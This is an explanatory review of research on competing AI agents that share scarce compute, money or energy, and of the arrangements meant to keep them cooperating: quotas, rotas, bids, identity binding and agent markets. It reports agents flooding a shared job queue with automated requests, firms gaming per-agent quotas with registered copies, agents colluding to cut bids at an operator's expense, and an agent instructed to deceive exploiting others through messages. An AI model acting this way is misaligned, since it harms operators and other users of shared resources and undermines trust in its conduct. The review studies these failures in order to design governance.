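# Coalitions and shared governance among competing AI systems under resource pressure

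## Competing AI systems, scarce resources and what stability means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal its user or operator set. Many companies now run agents that draw on the same chips, network links, electricity, budgets and files. Agents are under resource pressure when their combined demand for a shared resource exceeds the supply. Researchers and policymakers have proposed arrangements to keep agents from ruining what they share, such as quotas, fines, mediators, contracts, alliances and treaties. Most of the tools for judging these arrangements come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

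In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated five agents that share one server and produce images, text, video, code and speech. Their agents served one system, but we assume here that each belongs to a different firm, which doesn't change the arithmetic. The server supplies 20 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) in each round. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 teraflops, and more compute always improves its output. If the requests total 20 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they total more, the server multiplies every request by (20/total)².

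If all five agents request 4, the requests fit exactly. If all five request 8, the total is 40, the multiplier is one quarter, and each agent gets 2, so the server delivers half of what it could. Even so, under this formula, an agent that cares only about its own compute does best by requesting 8, whatever the other four do. If four agents ask for 4 and the fifth asks for 8, the fifth gets about 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8. If four ask for 8 and the fifth asks for 4, the fifth gets 1.2 instead of the 2 it would get by also asking for 8.

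Huang and colleagues tried to stop the overload by changing the agents' instructions. One version put the agent's own output first and avoiding overload second, another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third versions reduced the overload, but none of the three ended it. Some agents never lowered their requests, even though every round included a report of the losses overload had caused. The experiment was small, with five rounds per run and three repetitions, but the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

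Google runs a real pool of this kind. According to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), the company has deals to share its chips with Anthropic and Meta while its own researchers wait in line. In March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted for Gemini, Google's AI model. According to Nusca's *Google* (2026), the shortfall delayed some of Meta's projects, and Meta urged its staff to use tokens, the units that measure AI use, sparingly.

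It is hard to say how widespread the shortage is. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year and capacity to serve them 3.4-fold, but called its estimates highly uncertain. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), cited figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that rents for Nvidia's top chips fell 10% that month, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. Elon Musk replied that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while rents for large, fast-linked clusters were still rising. His company SpaceX is building capacity to rent out, so he has a financial interest in the matter. Resource pressure also depends on the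 particular pool and time, so five agents on a 20-teraflop server face it even when chips are unsold elsewhere.

### Agents, companies and states

These conflicts involve parties at three levels: the agents that send requests, the companies that run the agents and buy capacity, and the states that regulate the companies. Each level deals with shortages differently. Companies make deals, and *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that bitter rivals were forming alliances to get computing power. States make rules, such as a recent US export control that, according to 凤凰网, meant new tenants were needed for about 300 megawatts of capacity that foreign customers had rented.

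An arrangement at one level may have no effect at another. If the five agents on the server agree to ask for 4 each, their agreement does not bind the firms, any of which can rewrite its agent's instructions or start a second agent. A capacity contract between Google and Meta sets how much capacity Meta receives but not how Meta's agents divide it. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would not shorten the queue at the server.

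Making every agent serve its owner faithfully would not necessarily prevent conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that well-aligned agents can still end up in conflict when their "principals" (whoever they act for) want different things. On the shared server, the agent most faithful to its own firm asks for 8.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study a two-party version of this structure called the prisoner's dilemma. Parties A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (ask for a modest share) or defect (ask for the maximum). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

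| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. A situation like this, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

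Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either party could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, such as going from 1, 1 to 2, 2. An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement lies on the Pareto frontier. Here the frontier includes mutual cooperation and the lopsided outcomes 3, 0 and 0, 3, because any move away from a lopsided outcome leaves the party that has 3 with less.

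From here on, an outcome is stable if it persists while each party pursues its own goal. Mutual defection is stable by that standard, so a stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. The proposed arrangements aim for an outcome that is stable and also better for the parties than 1, 1. Equilibrium means only that no party can gain by changing its action alone. A and B would both gain if they abandoned mutual defection together. For coalitions, which are groups of parties that coordinate their actions and share the result, it matters a good deal whether members can leave only one at a time or several together.

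A stable agreement can be unfair. Suppose A and B sign a contract to cooperate, pool their 4 points, and give 2.9 to A and 1.1 to B. If the only alternative is mutual defection, B does better to stay, so the agreement can last for years even if nobody thinks it is just. A stable agreement can also harm outsiders, whose losses do not appear in the matrix. If A and B are two shops and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, the shops get their 2 points each because their customers pay more.

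### Cooperative AI and three kinds of failure

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for treating cooperation as a field of AI research in its own right. Researchers had already worked on groups of interacting machines for decades. Dafoe and colleagues defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted the field to cover problems at every scale, from two drivers on a road to states preparing for a pandemic. They also wanted more work on mixed motives, where the parties' interests only partly align, because much research on groups of machines dealt with teams that share one goal, whose members have no reason to lie or break promises.

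Dafoe and colleagues sorted the skills of cooperation into understanding other parties, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions, which range from informal norms to legal systems. In one of their examples, car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Car B may be willing to make room, but only if A commits to moving on rather than staying in B's lane. Even if A understands this worry and signals its good intentions, B still has to decide whether to believe it. Understanding and communication are also not enough in a prisoner's dilemma played once. A may know the payoffs and have B's promise to cooperate, but A still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Commitments and institutions can change A's choice by changing the payoffs or removing an option.

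Hammond and colleagues approached the subject from the side of what goes wrong, and named three failures.

- **Miscoordination**: the agents have the same goal and fail to act together on it.
- **Conflict**: the agents have different but overlapping goals and reach an outcome off the Pareto frontier. This is wider than the everyday word. It takes in wars and lawsuits, and also a drained fishery, an overloaded server, or mutual defection in the matrix above.
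- **Collusion**: the agents cooperate where others need them to compete, at those others' expense.

In their own test of miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on an American rule of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling to the left, then put both on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both specialised models had been trained to make way for emergency vehicles, and either rule would have worked if both had followed it.

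Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' own goals work against the outcome people want and greater ability may make things worse. They also list seven conditions that contribute to these failures, including private information, feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other, and the difficulty of making credible promises. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the taxonomy, that most of these dynamics had yet to emerge.

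### The argument in six premises

Proposals for governing competing AI systems differ widely, but the arguments for them share the same basic form. The conclusion is that suitable arrangements can keep such systems in stable cooperation that the rest of the world can accept. This conclusion depends on all of the following premises.

1. Without arrangements, competing AI systems under resource pressure overload the resource, exhaust it or fight over it.
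2. Greater capability does not reliably cure this.
3. Some arrangement makes cooperation rational for each party.
4. Real agents find that arrangement and keep to it.
5. Their cooperation does not harm outsiders.
6. Someone can enforce the arrangement on parties that would rather leave.

Premise 1 concerns the baseline in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), where each agent decides alone at each step whether to request one unit of a limited resource. The agents cannot communicate, they do not know each other's strategies, and none has authority over the rest. The overloaded server fits the premise, but other results do not. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that spend energy on jobs that earn them energy. When the experimenters halved the supply of jobs from 12 a round to 6, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, the three small ones lasted to the end,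 and two agents became more efficient than before in the cooperative version of the game. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report underuse, the opposite of overload. Underuse is also wasteful, but capping requests, the obvious remedy for overload, would not reduce it. Premise 1 is therefore safer as a claim about what often happens.

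*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) provides direct evidence on premise 2. Seven language models, tiny by current standards, competed repeatedly for a resource with room for between one and six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half, populations that mixed different models and learned from reward overloaded the resource more often than a simple baseline did. With more room than that, the same populations almost never overloaded it. "Intelligence" here is a property of the population. Johnson adds that larger commercial models did even worse in the same game. These results are enough to support the premise, which needs only the word "reliably".

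Premise 3 is the easiest to establish in theory. Suppose each defector is fined 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then yields 1 and cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields −1 and cooperating yields 0. Cooperating yields more in both cases, as it would with any fine above 1. An addition like this, which makes cooperation rational without changing what the parties want, is a cooperation mechanism. The reworded instructions on the shared server do not qualify, because they were meant to change the agents' goals. That approach has a weakness among competitors, since each firm writes its own agent's instructions.

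A mechanism that works in theory may still fail with the agents that companies deploy. Premise 4 is about this gap, which was wide at the start of 2025. Hammond and colleagues reviewed methods by which agents learn to reward one another for cooperating, and found that these methods had not really been carried over to agents built on language models, or to real settings with the necessary monitoring.

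Premise 5 becomes harder to satisfy as premises 3 and 4 become easier, because agents that can make and keep a bargain can also do so against a third party. Dafoe and colleagues warned from the start that cooperative skill can help agents exclude others and is closely related to skill at coercion.

Someone also has to enforce the fine in premise 3, and who can do that depends on whether the parties are agents, companies or states. A server's operator can refuse to run an agent that overdraws. Companies can sue each other for breach of contract if a court has jurisdiction over both. No body has comparable power over the major states, so a treaty between them depends largely on what its members can observe of one another and what they are willing to do in response.

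## How agents overload limited capacity and how it can be divided

Congestion is the simplest kind of resource pressure. In each round, N agents draw on a fixed capacity C. Unused capacity is lost, and an overload does no harm to the next round. Wireless channels, car chargers and the server with 20 teraflops all work this way. Resources that regrow, such as fisheries, need other rules because fish caught today cannot breed.

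The standard example of congestion is the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Each week people decide separately whether to go, and they enjoy it only if the bar isn't too full. Any method of predicting the crowd fails once everyone uses it. If everyone expects an empty bar, for example, they all go and the bar is packed.

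### Seven small models

Johnson's seven small language models played a version of this game. In every round, each agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If C or fewer agents try, those who tried score +1 and those who held back score −1. If more than C try, the scores are reversed.

The models did not reason about the game in words. Each received a string of digits, which were the numbers of agents that had tried in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Outside code added up the probabilities the model gave to the digits 0 through C. The sum, f, is the model's forecast that there will be room. Each agent also had a disposition p between 0 and 1, and tried with probability

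p·f + (1 − p)(1 − f).

An agent with p = 1 is a follower, which acts on its forecast. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite of what its forecast suggests. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Each agent flips its own weighted coin and tries with probability C/N.
2. The models are identical, and their dispositions adjust to reward.
3. The models differ, all are followers, and none learns.
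4. The models differ and their dispositions adjust to reward.
5. As in level 4, but agents also sense one another and join factions with similar dispositions.

Johnson worked out the first two levels mathematically and simulated the other three for 500 rounds at each capacity, with 20 random seeds. Under scarcity, the simple coin-flip baseline did best and level 2 did worst. All five curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, and the crossover stayed near that value with 11 and 15 agents.

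The most striking case is C = 1, where the agents at level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the followers won 84.2% of the time. Johnson describes this as individual success alongside collective failure, but the success is rather hollow because the scoring rule counts agents that hold back as the winners of an overloaded round. Agents that tried to use the resource could have won in at most 8.5% of rounds, so about nine in ten of the followers' wins came from staying away from a resource that nobody could use. In one of Johnson's examples, a hospital ward where monitors and infusion pumps share a wireless channel, such a win would mean that a device sent no data.

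Factions reduced overload when the resource was scarce, and Johnson explains why with a sum of squares. If n agents always act together and try to use the resource with probability q, their demand is either n or 0, and its variance (a measure of how widely it swings) is n²q(1 − q). If factions act independently, their variances add up. Seven agents acting together therefore have a variance of 7²q(1 − q) = 49q(1 − q), while two factions of three and a loner, the usual pattern, have a variance of (3² + 3² + 1²)q(1 − q) = 19q(1 − q). Smaller swings mean fewer large overloads. With 15 agents, adding factions lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40, but raised it by 8.9 points at C/N = 0.67, where capacity was more plentiful.

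Swings alone can't explain an overload rate of 91.5%. Every overloaded round at C = 1 has at least two agents trying, so demand must have averaged at least 1.8, nearly twice the capacity. A possible reason is that Johnson spaced the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so their average is one half. If all seven models make the same forecast f, the average probability of trying is ½f + ½(1 − f), which is one half whatever f is. Expected demand then starts at 3.5 agents at every capacity. If demand stays near half the population, it will overload a resource with room for fewer than half and fit easily into one with room for more, which is the crossover Johnson found. Learning later changes the dispositions, so this may be only part of the explanation.

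The coin flips also had a large advantage, because their designer knew C and N and built the right rate into each agent, while the other agents never learned either number. With seven agents, coin flips at rate C/N still overload the resource in 26% to 36% of rounds at every capacity. They look good under scarcity because the learning agents do so badly there. The factions are artificial too, since outside code sorted the agents into them, and Johnson leaves open whether such agents would form groups on their own. The experiment is good evidence that simple learning from reward can fail to find a safe rate of access, but weaker evidence that intelligence causes the overloads.

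### Larger models and a flooded queue

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and the same scoring rule. They told every agent both the number of agents (N) and the capacity (C), so missing information cannot explain the results. With four agents and room for two, large commercial models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies and 31.25% for fair coin flips.

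Coin flips are a demanding standard here, because the agents were told to collect points. Against three opponents that flip fair coins, an agent wins half the time by trying and only one time in eight by holding back, so it should always try. If all four agents instead try with a probability of about 0.65, none can gain by changing its own probability, and they overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to what self-interest predicts, and only the large ones did clearly worse.

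Even that difference is uncertain, because the runs also varied in the personalities the prompts assigned and in how the agents randomised. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that this may have distorted the comparison. When three large models competed for one unit, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. Across all the experiments, no group of agents settled near the rate C/N. Three agents tried in every round and never got a unit, while three others held back so often that they went 100 rounds without one.

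Mori and Johnson suspect that the agents' similarity is to blame. If each of N agents tries with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With seven agents and perfect correlation, this is 49p(1 − p), the same 49 as for a single herd.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, measured how correlated agents' choices are in a related game, where 11 agents choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In mixed groups, the choices of any two Pro agents had a correlation of about 0.22 to 0.25, while the Flash-Lite agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. Among seven agents, a correlation of 0.25 makes the variance of total demand 2.5 times what it would be if they chose independently.

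The stronger model lost its advantage as more agents used it. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than its ten Flash-Lite rivals, although this difference was small and noisy. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points less than the others. Six of 11 agents are a majority, so whenever they all choose the same side, they lose. This would happen to any six agents that shared a rule. Chong and colleagues also tried giving every agent a private random number, which it could have used to randomize its choice. Few choices followed the number, and the Pro agents' advantage did not return. The study was a pilot, with one to three runs per setting.

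These results refine the argument's second premise, that greater capability does not reliably fix overload. A better model may help the first firm that adopts it but make the group worse off once most firms have it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in a setting closer to real work. Agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

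Anthropic attributes failures like this to conformity among agents built on the same model. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of their work exactly the same name. But the flooded queue probably had another cause too, because even agents that thought quite differently would have had reason to flood it. An agent at the bar loses a point when it goes on a crowded night, whereas an agent that sends an extra request to the queue loses almost nothing and may get a job in ahead of the others.

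Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but talking may not be enough to prevent overload. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the agents could communicate, but attendance still hovered slightly above capacity, according to Mori and Johnson.

### Coin flips, rotas and quotas

Agents that decide independently and at random whether to use a limited resource cannot avoid both overloading it and leaving capacity unused. If seven agents share a resource that can serve two at a time, and each tries to use it with probability 2/7, average demand is exactly two, but they overload the resource in 32% of rounds. If nobody gets served during an overload, they use an average of only 0.9 of the 2 units. Lowering the probability to 1/7 cuts overloads to about 7% of rounds, but then nobody tries in 34% of rounds, and average use falls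 to 0.8 units.

A rota can divide two units of capacity among seven agents without overloading the resource. Agents 1 and 2 go in the first round, 3 and 4 in the second, 5 and 6 in the third, 7 and 1 in the fourth, and so on. After seven rounds, each agent has had two turns and no unit has gone unused. Johnson, who co-founded a firm that advises on AI deployment, recommends identical cheap software for a city with seven electric cars and two chargers. That software would have to contain the rate 2/7, and a city that can install the rate in every car could install a rota instead.

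Under the bar's scoring rule, the rota is also an equilibrium. An agent that goes out of turn becomes the third to try, so it scores −1, the same as if it had waited. An agent that skips its turn gives up a point. But on the server with 20 teraflops, an agent gains by asking for more than its 4, so the operator has to turn the agreement into a quota by refusing any request above 4.

Even when agents are willing to share, rotas and quotas require someone to keep an up-to-date list of them. Johnson doubts that small devices can always reach a coordinator, because of weak batteries, delays and possible attacks. A rota needs less contact than most schemes, since a device with the list and a clock can work out its own turns.

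The bigger drawback is that equal shares ignore need. Suppose one agent on the server has work for only 2 teraflops, another could use 6, and the rest need 4 each. Equal quotas of 4 leave 2 teraflops idle while the second agent has 2 fewer than it could use. The operator could ask the agents what they need, but because the server is free, each has a reason to exaggerate.

### Sharing by bids

Charging agents for capacity makes it expensive to exaggerate how much they need. In 1997, the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a method for communication networks in which each user pays what it bids and receives a share of the capacity proportional to its bid. The shares always add up to the capacity, so users cannot overload the resource.

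Suppose two agents share one unit of compute. Agent A values the whole unit at 2 and agent B values it at 1, with smaller amounts worth proportionally less. The best total is 2, which requires giving everything to A. If A bids a and B bids b, their payoffs are

A: 2a/(a + b) − a

B: b/(a + b) − b.

Each agent raises its bid until a further increase would cost as much as it brings in. For A this means 2b = (a + b)², and for B it means a = (a + b)². So A bids twice as much as B, which gives a = 4/9 and b = 2/9. A receives 2/3 of the unit and B receives 1/3. The total value is 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3, which is 5/6 of the maximum possible value.

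The missing sixth comes from A limiting its bid, because a higher bid would win it more compute but also raise the price of the compute it already gets. If A ignored its own effect on the price, it would keep raising its bid until it had the whole unit, and nothing would be lost.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that with two or more users there is exactly one equilibrium, and that such losses are at most 25% of the best possible total value. In the worst case, one user values the whole capacity at 1 and a great many others value it at about 1/2. The first user gets half the capacity, worth 1/2, and the others share the rest, worth about 1/4. The total is about 3/4, compared with 1 if the first user had all of it. The same guarantee holds for networks with several links.

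The proof assumes that each extra bit of capacity is worth no more to a user than the last. An AI job that is useless below some minimum amount of compute breaks this assumption. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) notes that the proof also assumes users know how much everyone else values the resource, which competing firms seldom know. The 75% refers to value before payment. In the example, the agents pay the operator 2/3 in total and keep only 1 between them.

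Bidders therefore have a common interest in paying less. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested whether language-model agents would act on it. In one game, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource, and makes a profit of 0.5. When the prompt asked agents to maximise profit in the current round only, they moved to this equilibrium. In a longer prompt, the researchers explained that if all bids fell by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would save money, and they advised the agents to signal with a low bid and punish rivals that took advantage. With that prompt, the agents moved toward very low bids, where profits are higher (0.9 each if both bid 0.1).

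This is good evidence that agents can carry out such a plan, but the prompt gave them most of it. The low bids are also fragile, because an agent whose rival bids 0.1 does best by bidding about 0.35, which earns it 1.2 instead of 0.9. Bids therefore stay low only if agents expect to be punished later for raising them.

Lower bids also don't improve how the resource is divided. If agents A and B above both halved their bids, A would still get 2/3 and the total value would still be 5/3, so the agents would gain exactly what the operator lost. An operator that relies on the payments to build more capacity has a reason to prevent agents from lowering their bids together, and Yao and colleagues may have found a way. When several agents could see only the sum of all bids, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, even though the sum mathematically contains everything an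 agent needs to work out its payoff.

### Agents that copy themselves

Quotas and rotas depend on a reliable count of the agents. Suppose five firms run one agent each on the 20-teraflop server, and the operator gives every agent an equal quota of 4. One firm then registers five more copies of its agent. There are now ten agents with quotas of 2, so that firm gets 12 teraflops and the other four get 2 each. Every firm has the same reason to make copies, so the social dilemma that arose over requests now arises over registrations. If every firm adds five copies, each gets 4 teraflops again.

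Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Such attacks seriously threaten any rule that counts participants, because copying an agent takes very few resources. Sharing capacity by bids avoids this weakness, since a firm that splits one bid among six copies gets the same total share for the same money.

For rules that divide capacity by number of participants, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A system checks the identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The operator could then set one quota per firm, however many agents the firm runs. The owner's name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary. Chan and colleagues also suggest giving each running agent an ID, which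 could link any helper agents it creates back to it.

An ID only helps if agents have to use it. Chan and colleagues describe separate channels for agents, with looser limits than the channels people use, to give agents a reason to choose them. An agent that can pass for a human could still use both kinds of channel. Attackers might steal IDs, and records that tie every action to an owner threaten privacy, including that of whistleblowers.

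Standards for agent identity are developing, but they solve only part of the problem. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent can act differently each time it gets the same prompt, so its behaviour cannot be used to identify it. Standards bodies mostly treat agents as running programs and issue them digital credentials, and one scheme ties each credential to the agent's owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to reputation, so that agents can disregard favourable reviews of another agent if many of them come from identities with one owner.

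According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard can guarantee that two AI voters are distinct. Existing methods can check that an account belongs to a unique human, for example with an eye scan, but they do not work for agents, which have no bodies. The paper suggests that agents might have to put down a deposit.

Counting owners may be enough to divide capacity. A company can still cheat by setting up subsidiaries and registering each as a separate owner. But verifying ownership makes extra identities more expensive, because founding a subsidiary takes time and money, unlike copying an agent.

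### Markets for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine the fairness of quotas with the flexibility of bids. Bidding favours whoever has the most money, so every user would start with the same amount of a special currency. Their agents would spend it in auctions for compute, data, specialised tools and priority in the queue.

If the currency bought only one thing and expired after each round, every agent would spend all of it and get an equal share. The market would have the same result as an equal quota but be more complicated to run. A market becomes useful when there are several things to buy. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and one needs chips during the day while the other's work can wait until night. Equal quotas would give each user half the chips at both times. With credits, the first user's agent can spend everything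 on daytime chips and the second's on nighttime chips, so each user gets all the chips for half the time.

Tomašev and colleagues take their standard of fairness from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. An allocation passes Dworkin's envy test if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. In the example, neither user would want to swap.

Even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may gain an advantage by bidding more skilfully or getting more out of the same compute. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that stronger AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People without an agent would have no say in the prices. A fixed sum for every user also brings back the problem of copies, because each false identity would collect its own budget. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that users prove they are unique humans before receiving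 any currency. That could work for personal assistants, but a market among firms would need some other basis for equal budgets.

*Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes an auction platform where teams of agents compete for tasks, so the platform allocates work as well as resources.

A market would not stop similar agents from acting alike. If most of them run on the same few models, they could all bid for the same hour, see the price jump, and switch to another hour together. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that they attribute to automated trading. They recommend keeping the agents' currency partly separate from ordinary money and having humans oversee exchanges between the two, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread to the rest of the economy.

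## Communication, norms and sanctions for resources that can be exhausted

Economists call something a common-pool resource if it is hard to restrict access to it and one user's consumption leaves less for the others. The 20-teraflop server fits this definition within each round, but it returns to full capacity at the start of the next. In fisheries, pastures and aquifers, overuse also reduces the amount available in the future, and a stock that falls far enough never recovers.

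Much of the research on how AI agents treat a resource that can be exhausted uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

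If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can continue indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and these grow to 50. The next month the agents try to take 75 tons again and empty the lake. Each has then caught 25 tons in total, compared with the 120 it would have caught by taking 10 a month for a year.

Each agent is tempted to take more while the others hold back. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each. The lake drops from 100 tons to 40 and regrows to 80. To get it back to 100, the group has to leave 50 tons in the water, so it can catch only 30 the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 6 tons more than if everyone had taken 10 each month. The other four each catch 4 tons less, and the group as a whole catches 10 tons less.

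Few of the resources AI agents share replenish themselves as fish stocks do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a shared API credit, which is prepaid access to an online service. Agents can exhaust it, and no rate of use is sustainable unless someone adds more credit. Experiments with fisheries are therefore better evidence about whether agents restrain themselves than about how much they should take.

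### What helped in GovSim

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times across the fishery and two other settings with the same arithmetic (sheep on a pasture and factories on a river). GPT-4o, the best model, kept the resource alive for the full year in 8 runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did, and usually ruined the resource in the first month. All of these models are now long out of date, so the results about what changed the outcomes are more useful than the scores.

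The agents could talk to each other after each month's catch. When the researchers removed these conversations for the four models that succeeded most often, overuse rose by 22%. About half of the agents' messages were negotiation, often over catch limits, and only about 1% were excuses or punishment.

The researchers also tried a prompt based on a moral question, "What if everybody does that?" With this prompt, the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the added sentence also included how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. Many models were bad at calculating this, so part of the improvement may have come from the number rather than the moral reasoning.

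The norms that agents reached by talking were easy to disrupt. In one test, four agents had three months to establish norms before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. Runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15. In one of the better runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### When demand exceeds regrowth

GovSim shows that agents can exhaust a shared resource, but not how scarce it must be before they do. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varies the scarcity. Four copies of one model play households with spare electricity by day and too little at night. They share a reserve that holds 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maintain its own electricity supply and a warning that heavy use of the reserve can reduce the reserve's future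 capacity. The agents cannot communicate.

The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full. If S is the amount in the reserve, K its capacity and r a growth rate, then each round adds

rS(1 − S/K).

Together, the four households need about 11 kWh from the reserve each night. In the harshest setting r is 0.611, so a half-full reserve regains 9.2 kWh a round. If it falls to 10 kWh, it regains only 5.1 kWh, and an empty reserve regains nothing. But the initial shortfall is only less than half a kWh per household, under 5% of what each one uses at night, and the agents could switch off some of their demand.

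When regrowth could cover demand, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept the reserve at or very near the level where it regrows fastest. When demand was 10% above the maximum regrowth, all three let the reserve fall below that level. At 20% above, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run and affected the same agents that had caused them.

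Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with two calculations. In one, a social planner chooses a single policy for all four households to maximise their total service. In the other, each household maximises its own service given what the others do, which economists call open access. Both depend on a discount factor, the weight that each round gets relative to the one before. Even selfish households preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95, where service ten rounds away counts for about 60% as much as service now. At 0.90, where it counts for about 35%, they run it down about as badly as Grok did.

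Selfishness alone doesn't explain the collapse, since selfish but patient agents would have avoided it. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, but they may equally have misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to anticipate one another. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The calculations also allow only simple policies, in which a household always contributes, saves and requests the same fractions.

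This is some of the clearest evidence so far for the argument's first premise, that competing systems without arrangements overuse what they share. It also supports the condition in the premise, because the trouble began only when demand exceeded what the reserve could replace.

### Promises, imitation and votes

The energy agents had no way to agree on a limit. Letting them communicate might help, but communication also helps agents that lie. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested the effects of communication with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one move in ten went wrong by accident, and messages let ordinary agents explain themselves. After both players had defected, messages raised the chance that an ordinary agent would go back to cooperating from 9%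 to 22%.

The same researchers then had four agents choose each round between picking apples and doing the cleaning that keeps the apples growing. They told one agent to deceive the others and the other three to be benevolent. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.8 points a round and the others 2.1 each. With messages, the deceiver earned 7.1 and the others 1.4. Messages slightly raised the group's total, but the deceiver's gain was larger than the group's. The other agents could not stop cleaning for the deceiver without also stopping for each other, whereas an agent in a two-player game can stop cooperating with a partner that lies.

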